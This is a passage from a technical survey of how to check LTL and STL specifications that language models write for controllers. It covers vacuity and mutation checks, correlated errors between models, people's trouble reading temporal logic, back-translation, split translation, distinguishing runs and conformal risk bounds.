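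Checking that the whole formula is non-trivial would not reveal the empty clause, because other clauses restrict the vehicle. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes a finer test. A specification is inherently vacuous if changing part of it gives a simpler formula with the same meaning. Such a specification is vacuous in every system that satisfies it. This formula is inherently vacuous because deleting the empty clause does not change which runs the formula allows.

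### Looking for gaps

None of these checks finds a rule that is missing from the specification. Coverage checks are an indirect way to look for such gaps. In mutation coverage, a program makes a small change to the controller and runs the model checker again. If the change alters the controller's behaviour but every formula still passes, the specification does not constrain that behaviour.

Suppose a controller waits for pedestrians on its left to clear before it turns left, and a mutation deletes this condition. The changed controller may turn left towards a pedestrian, and none of the fifteen driving formulas forbids this. They forbid turning right with a pedestrian on the right and going straight with one in front. The only other formula about pedestrians is G(pedestrian → F stop), which any later stop satisfies.

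Mutation found this gap only because the original controller had a condition for pedestrians at the left. If a language model omits that condition when it writes the controller, there is nothing to delete. Shashank also uses a check that needs no controller. It searches for two runs that satisfy the specification and are identical up to some step, where the system receives the same inputs but responds differently. At the junction, the search could return two runs that reach a step with a green left-turn light, a pedestrian at the left and no cars, where the vehicle turns in one run and stops in the other.

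This check also reports harmless choices that the specifications leave open, such as whether the vehicle waits a moment on a clear road, so a person has to sort the results. It uses only the existing propositions, so it cannot reveal that rules about cyclists and speed are missing.

### A vehicle that never moves

A vehicle that stops at every step satisfies at least twelve of the fifteen driving formulas. Yang and colleagues do not give this count, but it follows from their printed list:

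| What the formulas require | Number | Vehicle that always stops |
|---|---|---|
| no turning or going straight under certain conditions | 8 | satisfies all |
| an eventual stop, for example after a stop sign | 3 | satisfies all |
| one of the four actions at every step | 1 | satisfies it |
| eventual movement after a green light or at a clear stop sign | 3 | violates each one whose condition arises |

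Satisfying twelve of fifteen specifications is a score of 80 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for the controllers from Llama 2 before fine-tuning. That score would also earn a "verified pass" in the comparison of industrial control programs by Tu and colleagues.

The stationary vehicle can score even higher at a junction with no green light and no stop sign, because the three formulas about movement hold vacuously there. Yang and colleagues also model a roundabout and a junction with a wide median. These models appear to contain only cars and pedestrians, so the stationary vehicle would satisfy all fifteen formulas in them. A vehicle that drove straight on would violate one formula, G(¬green traffic light → ¬go straight), because "green traffic light" would always be false.

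A vacuity check would expose the stationary vehicle, but the number of formulas it flags depends on how vacuity is defined. A check that looks only for conditions that never arise flags four of the twelve formulas, those whose condition includes a movement, such as G(go straight → ¬pedestrian in front). A broader check, which looks for any part of a formula that makes no difference to whether the formula holds, flags all twelve. For example, the vehicle satisfies G(car from left → ¬turn right), but it also satisfies G ¬turn right, so the condition about the car makes no difference.

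### A left turn that became less careful

For a left turn at a light with a left-turn signal, Llama 2's answer before fine-tuning was roughly this:

1. Approach the traffic light.
2. Wait for the left-turn light to turn green.
3. When it is green, wait for oncoming traffic to clear.
4. Turn left.

The controller built from this answer violated one of the fifteen formulas. It forbids turning left without a green left-turn light while there is a car from the left, from the right or opposite. The likely reason is that the light can change while the vehicle waits for traffic, and step 4 does not include another look at it. After fine-tuning, the answer was:

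1. Observe the left-turn light.
2. If it is not green, stop.
3. If it is green, turn left.

This version corrects the fault and satisfies all fifteen formulas, but the instruction to wait for oncoming traffic has gone.

Another formula forbids turning left when a car comes from the left. The new controller ignores cars, so it can satisfy this formula only if the environment model never has a car coming from the left while the left-turn light is green. This means that nobody on the crossing road runs a red light in the model. If the designers added drivers who run red lights, the check would fail and reveal that the controller ignores cars.

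Adding oncoming drivers who run a red light would not have this effect. The formulas about oncoming cars apply only when the left-turn light is not green, so the new controller may turn in front of such a driver without violating any of them. The deleted instruction dealt with this case.

The rule G(opposite car → ¬turn left) would probably be too strong, because the cars opposite are often waiting at their own red light. A better rule needs a proposition for an opposite car that is moving towards the junction, and a sensor that can detect that movement.

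### Ranking controllers by a count

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 to prefer whichever answer satisfied more formulas. An answer that only told the vehicle to stop would have satisfied at least twelve, compared with nine for a typical answer from the untrained model, so it would have ranked higher. There is no sign that Llama 2 learned to give such answers, and both of its published answers after training include a turn.

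The number of satisfied formulas can also be higher for a careless controller than for a careful one. A careful left-turn controller turns only if the light is green and there is no oncoming traffic. If the environment model lets oncoming traffic continue forever, this controller may never move, and it then violates one or two of the formulas that require movement. A controller that ignores traffic satisfies all fifteen. If the model rules out endless traffic, the two controllers tie, so training on this count does not favour the careful one.

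The ranking would be safer if the program rejected any controller that violates a formula about movement before comparing the counts, though it would have to check that these formulas do not hold vacuously. It could also keep some rules out of the training. If fine-tuning on the fifteen formulas made controllers more likely to satisfy a held-out rule such as G(pedestrian at left → ¬turn left), that would be evidence that Llama 2 had learned some general caution. The published scores cannot show this because they count only the training formulas.

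### Mistakes that the controller and the formulas share

A missing rule is especially hard to notice when the author of the controller has overlooked the same danger. A wrong rule can be hard to notice for a similar reason. In one example from PLCWorld, the benchmark that runs industrial control programs in a simulated plant, a gripper has to release a workpiece onto a receiver. The input signal X22 becomes true when the receiver *has received* the workpiece. The language model, GPT-5.5, seems to have taken it to mean that the receiver was *ready*, so its program waited for X22 before opening the gripper.

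The Agents4PLC workflow also generated the formal properties for this program, and two of them contained the same mistake. In LTL, their content is roughly

G(open gripper → X22).

The program passed its check but failed under all three test conditions in the simulated plant. The gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scan cycles of each test because the receiver could not confirm receipt until the gripper had opened. Kim and colleagues present this as an example of how such a failure happens, not as a measure of how often it does.

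An ordinary vacuity check would not have caught the mistake. The verification let every input take any value, so X22 could become true while the gripper was still closed. The gripper then opened in some of the checked runs, and the property did not look vacuous. If the plant model had allowed receipt only after release, the gripper would never have opened, and the same property would have held vacuously. An over-approximate environment model therefore makes a pass more trustworthy but makes a vacuity check less trustworthy, because the model can include triggers that never occur in reality.

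Shashank's experiments give some idea of how often wrong checks accept faulty work. In the hardware study, language models wrote formulas for four designs without seeing the designs. Only 44 of the 98 formalisations were equivalent to the intended meaning. On faulty designs, the formulas passed 56 of 244 violated requirements, or 23 per cent. Most of the faults were planted in designs that the language models had not written, so this figure is not explained by models making the same mistake in a design and its formula.

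In a second study, three Claude models wrote programs and tests for ten tasks. Each request contained two conflicting rules. In one, a shop offered free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but adding an item was never supposed to lower the total. A $49.99 basket cost $54.98 with shipping, so adding a one-cent item lowered the total to $50. All 33 violations of the requests passed the models' own tests, partly because the models kept working until those tests passed. More surprisingly, all three models resolved the conflict in the same way in nine of the ten tasks.

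### How much a different author helps

Suppose two authors each misread one requirement in ten. If their mistakes are independent, they both misread one requirement in a hundred. If each misreads half of the requirements that the other misreads, they both misread five in a hundred. A faulty controller passes if both authors misread a requirement in the same way.

People make correlated mistakes too. As Shashank notes, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in 1986 that independently written versions of a program fail together more often than they would if their failures were statistically independent. Some inputs are difficult to handle, and some sentences are easy for anyone to misread.

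Language models may have a worse version of this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested them on multiple-choice questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

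Using a model from another company does not guarantee that its errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from Google and Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but a second good model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

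Having a person write the formula probably adds more independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters. None of these studies involved temporal logic, and in multiple-choice tests some wrong answers coincide by chance. The figures also do not compare people's errors with those of language models, which is the relevant comparison when a person writes the formula and a model writes the controller. If the person and the model rely on the same ambiguous description of X22, both may misread it, but a person who knows the plant can often tell that a receiver cannot confirm a delivery before it happens.

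An independent specification can still be wrong, and people write bad ones too. IBM's engineers worked without language models, and their formulas often passed vacuously. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) used a language model to compare existing hardware designs with their documentation, and found nine real contradictions in designs that served as the correct reference.

Benchmark answer keys can contain mistakes too. Tu and colleagues had engineers audit Agents4PLC, a published benchmark for testing whether programs are correct. The engineers found defects in the answer key for 43 of its 117 tasks (37 per cent). The corrections addressed wrong constants, contradictory properties, properties that were always true, and thresholds that the requirement did not support. Tu and colleagues do not say whether people or language models wrote the faulty properties.

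## Ways to check a specification written by a language model

In most projects, a person checks the specification by comparing each formula with its requirement, as Tu and colleagues' engineers did with that answer key. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as mandatory in safety-critical fields such as avionics. The comparison only works if reviewers can tell what a formula permits, and several experiments suggest they often can't.

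### How well people read temporal logic

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and numerical comparisons to LTL. For example, G₍₄₇₀,₄₉₁₎(z < 1.69) means z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491. Participants saw a starting position and constraints on the blue team's moves, and had to say whether every plan that obeyed the constraints would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could obey them. A specification that permits a losing plan is too weak, so the task is close to what a reviewer does before model checking.

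Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, whereas always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. They tended to answer "valid", so they usually recognised valid specifications but misjudged more than half of those that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they have found one winning plan. This bias is a problem when reviewing a language model's formulas, which seem to be too weak more often than too strong.

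The 13 participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The game was new to everyone and little depended on the answers, so engineers reviewing rules for a system they know well may do better. Still, Siu and colleagues looked at 25 papers claiming that people can interpret temporal logic specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone.

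Practice has not clearly helped so far. In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had 55 people judge longer specifications as valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the specification before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a program also checked that the routes obeyed the specification.

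Accuracy was 62 per cent without the exercise, 66 per cent with it, and 67 per cent with the program's feedback. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The differences were not statistically significant, but the analysis seems to have covered only about fifteen people per group and could easily have missed a small benefit. The exercise was also weak because three winning routes are poor evidence that no losing route exists, and participants still had to think of the losing one themselves.

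LTL causes trouble even for people who have studied it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) started their research after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk, and an audience with some knowledge of the logic didn't notice. They then gave short exercises to students on a logic course and to researchers who had used LTL before. The table shows how often the answers were wrong:

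| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 later students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Judge whether a given run satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |

(The last row is a count of the errors that Greenman and colleagues classified, so the true rates may be slightly higher.)

Reviewers mostly read formulas, which people do better than writing them, but they can overlook a missing G. The formula red → X X X red has no G, so it applies only at the first step of a run, yet several students and researchers explained it as a rule for every step. A reviewer who made the same mistake would approve "car from left → ¬turn right" as the right-turn rule. This error matters a lot here because language models sometimes leave out the G. Omitting it was also the most common mistake when Greenman and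 colleagues' participants wrote formulas themselves.

Other readers overlooked runs in which nothing happens. Asked about G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)), some answered that a red light blinks forever, but the formula also holds if the light never comes on. Readers had even more trouble with "until": about half of the first group of students, and nine of the eleven later ones, wrongly thought that x U y allows runs in which y never occurs.

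Even specialists can misread a formula. Greenman and colleagues describe (G red) U ¬red, which some participants wrote, as unsatisfiable. But by the usual definition of U, any run that starts with the red light off satisfies it, because there is no earlier step at which G red would have to hold.

### Back-translation into English

If a user has trouble reading the symbols, a program can translate the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it. Bayat and colleagues' system for a two-wheeled robot does this. The program uses one fixed phrase for each operator, so the user sees what the formula actually means, even if that differs from what was intended.

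Translating the formula back into English should expose some of the errors described in earlier sections. The right-turn rule whose G covers only its first part would read roughly "Either the vehicle never turns right, or at the first step there is no car from the left and no pedestrian at the right." A reader can see that this lets the vehicle turn right at a later step even when a car or pedestrian is there. The weak pedestrian rule, G(pedestrian → F stop), would become "At every step, if there is a pedestrian, the vehicle eventually stops." This allows the vehicle to drive over the crossing and stop a mile later, but a reader may not notice because the sentence sounds reasonable.

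A language model should not translate the formula back into English, because it may mistranslate an odd formula as the sensible rule it resembles. When Bayat and colleagues asked language models only to reword English sentences, the models often changed the meaning.

FRETish, a restricted form of English for writing requirements, gives every sentence exactly one meaning in LTL, but a user who hasn't learned the definitions could easily approve the wrong sentence. For example, "upon limit" refers to the moment a limit is first exceeded, while "whenever limit" refers to every step at which it is exceeded. If a sensor is over its limit for two steps and an aircraft's autopilot commands a pull-up only at the first, the autopilot obeys "upon limit, immediately pull up" but breaks "whenever limit, immediately pull up".

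The most closely related evidence on back-translation is also discouraging. Siu and colleagues showed participants some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The main difficulty may therefore be imagining all the runs that a rule permits, which is no easier in English. However, the text followed the formulas closely, and freer wording might have worked better. The task was also harder than confirming that a sentence matches an instruction. It remains unclear how many wrong formulas a confirmation step like Bayat and colleagues' would catch.

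Back-translation also reveals little about grounding. The phrase "car from left" looks right whether or not the proposition covers bicycles. For robots, a picture may be more useful. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes LIMP, a system that turns an instruction into explicit task constraints and builds a map for that instruction, so people can inspect how the robot interpreted the instruction. On the map, a user could notice that the robot has chosen the wrong table, which the words "go to the table" would not reveal.

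### Translation by parts

A long formula is hard to review because a mistake can be anywhere in it. The tool nl2spec therefore has a language model split the requirement into fragments and translate each one, so that the user can correct a fragment without rewriting the rest. For the right-turn rule, one fragment might be "a car from the left or a pedestrian at the right", with the translation

car from left ∨ pedestrian at right.

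If the language model had written ∧ here, the user could fix that symbol. But the language model then assembles the full formula from the fragments, and it can still misplace the brackets.

*Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024) presents SynthTL, which was developed for hardware designs and uses a program instead of the language model to combine the formulas for fragments of a specification. SynthTL arranges the fragments in a tree. The top fragment might be "never turn right while A", with the formula G(A → ¬turn right), and the fragment below it is the one that A stands for. The program replaces A with the lower fragment's formula, in brackets. The user reviews each small formula and each split into fragments, but not the complete formula.

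Mendoza and colleagues used SynthTL on the AMBA AHB bus protocol from the chip designer Arm, which governs how parts of a chip exchange data. This is one of the formulas:

G((HREADY ∧ ¬HWRITE ∧ (HTRANS_SEQ ∨ HTRANS_NONSEQ)) → X(OUT_DATA ↔ HRDATA))

It requires that whenever a read is in progress and the bus is ready, the output at the next step equals the data on the bus. The complete translations were much larger, averaging 434 symbols for descriptions of about 450 words.

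The final tree for one component, the bus controller, had 56 parts. Two options for each part would give 2⁵⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, complete formulas, which is about as many as the language model's suggestions allowed. But a person reviewing the options part by part would see only 112 small formulas. In practice, a person checked 96 translated parts, corrected 18 formulas and repaired 11 of the splits. The corrected formulas were on average 3 per cent of the length of the whole. The method therefore makes a very large translation manageable, but the number of corrections shows how much it depends on a reviewer who knows LTL and the protocol.

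SynthTL uses a model checker too. If the finished formula fails on the hardware design, the tool finds the parts that contribute to the failure. It can also search the interpretations that the user has accepted as reasonable for a combination that the design satisfies. This is useful when the design is known to be good, but risky when the purpose is to find faults in it. Suppose the farmer's "2 CO₂ readings of two trees" has two acceptable interpretations, and the robot's plan implements the one the farmer didn't want. The search will choose that interpretation because the plan satisfies it, hiding the disagreement that should have prompted a question.

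Some requirements are also hard to split this way. The meaning of "upon limit" depends on when the rule applies and how soon the response must come, so the phrase may not correspond to any single piece of the formula. Mendoza and colleagues later collected 218 requirements from ventilators, aircraft, robots and other systems, and found 101 that SynthTL could not split correctly.

### Runs that separate rival formulas

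Users who can't read LTL can often say whether a particular run is acceptable, and a program can use their answers to choose between candidate formulas. The program searches for a run that satisfies one of two formulas but not the other, using the same method that tests whether two formulas are equivalent, and shows that run to the user. Whether the user accepts or rejects the run, at least one of the two formulas is wrong, and the program can discard it.

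Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, give the example of a robot that picks up objects and delivers them. Two of the candidates are:

- A: G(pickup → F X deliver). After every pickup, a delivery follows at some later step.
- B: G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). After every pickup, a delivery follows later, with no other pickup in between.

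The program finds the finite run {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}, which separates them:

| Step | True at this step | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pickup | met, since there is a delivery at step 3 | broken, since another pickup comes before the delivery |
| 2 | pickup | met, since there is a delivery at step 3 | met, since the delivery comes next |
| 3 | deliver | nothing required | nothing required |

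The user only has to decide whether the robot may pick up a second object before it delivers the first. If it may not, formula A is too weak and the program discards it. If the robot has a tray and may carry several objects, formula B is too strong and the program keeps A.

This directly addresses the bias that Siu and colleagues found. Their participants had to imagine the losing plan, and many didn't, whereas here a program finds the troublesome run and shows it to the user. Siu and colleagues recommended trying example runs and asking people to choose between specifications instead of approving a single one.

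The number of questions depends on which runs the program chooses. LTLTalk, an earlier tool, picks a run that distinguishes the two most likely candidates, so with n candidates it may need n − 1 answers. Mendoza and colleagues' tool, ARTEMIS, looks for a run that satisfies about half of the remaining candidates. Each answer then removes about half of them, so a thousand candidates need about ten answers. ARTEMIS also splits the requirement into parts and asks about one part at a time, so each run involves fewer propositions. On the 218 requirements, ARTEMIS needed at most 11 answers per requirement, while LTLTalk needed up to 93.

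ARTEMIS gets its candidates from a language model, so the right formula may be missing. For 31 of the 218 requirements (about 14 per cent), Gemini 2.5 Flash made up to a thousand attempts without producing a formula that experts considered plausible. Newer models would probably fail less often. To compare the number of questions, Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' formulas to the candidates, so a good formula was always available. Without those additions, a user could answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong formula.

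Roy and Huang avoid this problem by having a program list every formula up to a certain size. In 180 trials on 36 target formulas, their method found a formula equivalent to the target every time, provided it compared its current guess with all the rivals. When any sequence of events was possible, it needed 16.2 answers on average, including ten about an initial random sample, and started from up to 5.1 million candidates. But the method only suits small formulas. The largest targets had seven symbols, and with a limit of nine, a trial took about 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. Dwyer and colleagues' formula for the lift has more than thirty symbols.

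Showing the user random runs instead of doing this search can miss most wrong formulas. If sixty random runs show no mistake, then with 95 per cent confidence the formula misjudges at most about 5 per cent of such runs. Roy and Huang tried this on 135 wrong formulas for simulated environments, including a taxi and an office, and sixty random runs exposed only three of them. The wrong formulas differed from the targets on runs that almost never came up by chance, which are often the runs that a safety rule is meant to cover.

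Both studies replaced users with a program that answered every question by consulting the correct formula. Real users will make mistakes, and because both methods permanently discard any formula that disagrees with an answer, a single mistake can remove the correct formula. If a user has an independent 95 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, the chance of getting 16 in a row right is only 44 per cent. Repeating some questions would help, but users might lose patience. The bias towards approval may also persist. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data, they found that people had more trouble recognising runs that broke a formula than runs that satisfied it. A user who accepts a run that breaks the intended formula will steer the program towards a formula that is too weak.

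Some runs can't be classified as acceptable or unacceptable. For example, a vehicle might go straight while a pedestrian is in front of it, then stop at the next step. Whether this is acceptable depends on the distance to the pedestrian and the length of a step, which the run doesn't include. A user's hesitation over such a run shows that the propositions are too coarse, but a program that accepts only "yes" or "no" won't record it.

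Roy and Huang also let users give hints in ordinary language, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". The right hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16 per cent. But each hint has to be translated into LTL, probably by a language model, and Roy and Huang assumed this translation was correct. When they used a wrong hint to narrow the search, the method found the target in only 58 of 100 trials.

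### A bound on the share of bad translations

The methods so far need somebody to look at every requirement. Conformal prediction uses past requirements to estimate how far a language model can be trusted on the next one. For each new requirement, it gives a set of answers large enough to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. ConformalNL2LTL, a method from 2025, applied this to translation into LTL. The system can go ahead if the set contains one formula, but to keep the guarantee, somebody has to choose when it contains several.

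Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, bound something closer to what users care about, namely the chance that the system issues a controller that violates the intended requirement. Their system works like this:

1. It asks a language model to translate the requirement ten times.
2. It throws out formulas that are malformed or unsatisfiable, groups the rest by meaning, and ranks the groups by size.
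3. It takes one formula from each of the k largest groups and joins them with "and".
4. It tries to synthesise a controller for the combined formula. If this fails, the system abstains, which means that it issues no controller.

Taking the conjunction of the formulas is a cautious choice. If the language model sometimes translates the pedestrian rule as G(pedestrian → F stop) and sometimes as G(pedestrian → stop), the conjunction is equivalent to the stronger version. The conjunction only has to entail the intended formula, not be equivalent to it. A larger k makes entailment more likely, but it also makes it more likely that no controller can satisfy the conjunction.

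To choose k, Bayat and Jungers use n past requirements whose intended formulas are known. For requirement i, let the loss Lᵢ(k) be 1 if the system issues a controller although the combined formula doesn't entail the intended one. Otherwise it is 0, including when the system abstains. For a permitted risk α, they take the smallest k for which

(L₁(k) + … + Lₙ(k) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the sum allows for the worst case on the new requirement. If no value of k meets the condition, the system always abstains. With this rule, the probability that the system issues a controller that can violate the intended requirement is at most α.

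This result assumes exchangeability, which means that the past requirements and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The assumption fails if users start to ask for different things. It can also fail if a user responds to an abstention by rewording the request until the system produces a controller, since those attempts are no longer drawn at random.

Bayat and Jungers tested the system on instructions for a vehicle that moves among coloured regions, using 300 formulas to choose k and another 826 to measure the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the translations.

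| Permitted risk | Issued, but formula did not entail the intended one | Controllers issued |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 13.49% | 84.55% |
| 20% | 16.40% | 86.33% |
| 25% | 22.89% | 89.54% |
| no bound, one translation | 22.68% | 88.54% |

At a permitted risk of 15 per cent, the system combined up to three formulas and avoided about two-fifths of the bad controllers, while issuing only slightly fewer controllers overall. At 10 per cent it abstained from every request, which met the risk limit but produced no controllers.

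The bound covers the combined chance that the system issues a controller and that the controller is wrong, but somebody who receives a controller wants to know how often issued controllers are wrong. In the 15 per cent setting, this rate is 13.49 / 84.55, or about 16 per cent, which is above the permitted risk. The true rate may be lower, since a controller can happen to satisfy a requirement that its formula doesn't entail.

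Asking the same language model ten times also has limits. When Bayat and Jungers combined all the different translations of each instruction, the result was satisfiable for 99.45 per cent of instructions but entailed the reference formula for only 82.22 per cent. For about one instruction in six, the ten attempts together still left out something the reference formula required. On VLTL-Bench, combining the translations raised the success rate from 80.95 to 83.33 per cent, the equivalent of one more correct formula out of 42. Some of the failures may be due to errors in the reference formulas, because people had reviewed only part of the vehicle benchmark.

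When a controller passes model checking, the guarantee covers every run of that controller in its environment model, including very rare ones. The conformal bound, by contrast, limits only the average error rate over requirements, so the errors can be concentrated in one type of request. Suppose one request in ten contains an exception such as "except in an emergency", and the language model gets all of these wrong but only 5 per cent of the others. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 per cent, which satisfies a limit of 15 per cent even though every user who asks for an exception gets a bad controller.

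In Bayat and Jungers' system, synthesis ensures that every run satisfies the combined formula, and calibration limits how often that formula is wrong. The overall guarantee is therefore no stronger than the one from calibration. For a specification of fifteen rules, each with a permitted risk of 15 per cent, the limits would allow an average of 2.25 wrong rules, but premise 4 allows none. The method is better suited to a farm robot that handles many small requests, and loses some data when it occasionally misreads one, than to the rules of a vehicle.

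### Choosing and combining checks

| Method | What the user must be able to do | Errors it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the formula | understand LTL and imagine unwanted runs | formulas that are too weak, especially a missing G |
| Back-translation | notice what an English sentence permits | a plausible sentence with a loophole, wrong grounding |
| Translation by parts | judge small formulas and how they fit together | a misreading that the user shares, requirements that don't split |
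| Separating runs | say whether a short run is acceptable | a right formula that is not among the candidates, one mistaken answer |
| Conformal methods | supply past requirements with correct formulas | errors concentrated in one kind of requirement, changes in what users ask for |

For a user who does not know LTL, separating runs look like the best choice. They show the user the unwanted behaviour and require a judgement that only the user can make. Mendoza and colleagues' experts found as many as 64 plausible meanings for one requirement for a medical ventilator. A few well-chosen runs can determine which of these the hospital wants, whereas skill in logic cannot. However, the evidence for this method still comes from simulated users, and an experiment like Siu and colleagues' would test it much better than another benchmark.

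A team can also combine these methods so that one catches errors another misses. It could collect candidate specifications from several language models and an engineer, use separating runs to choose among them, and then read a back-translation of the chosen one to look for errors that all the candidates share. The team could use a conformal method to select the requests that need these checks, but would have to recalibrate it as the requests changed.

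None of these methods can reveal that the specification leaves out cyclists, because the driving system has no proposition for a cyclist. Someone who knows the junction has to point out the omission.
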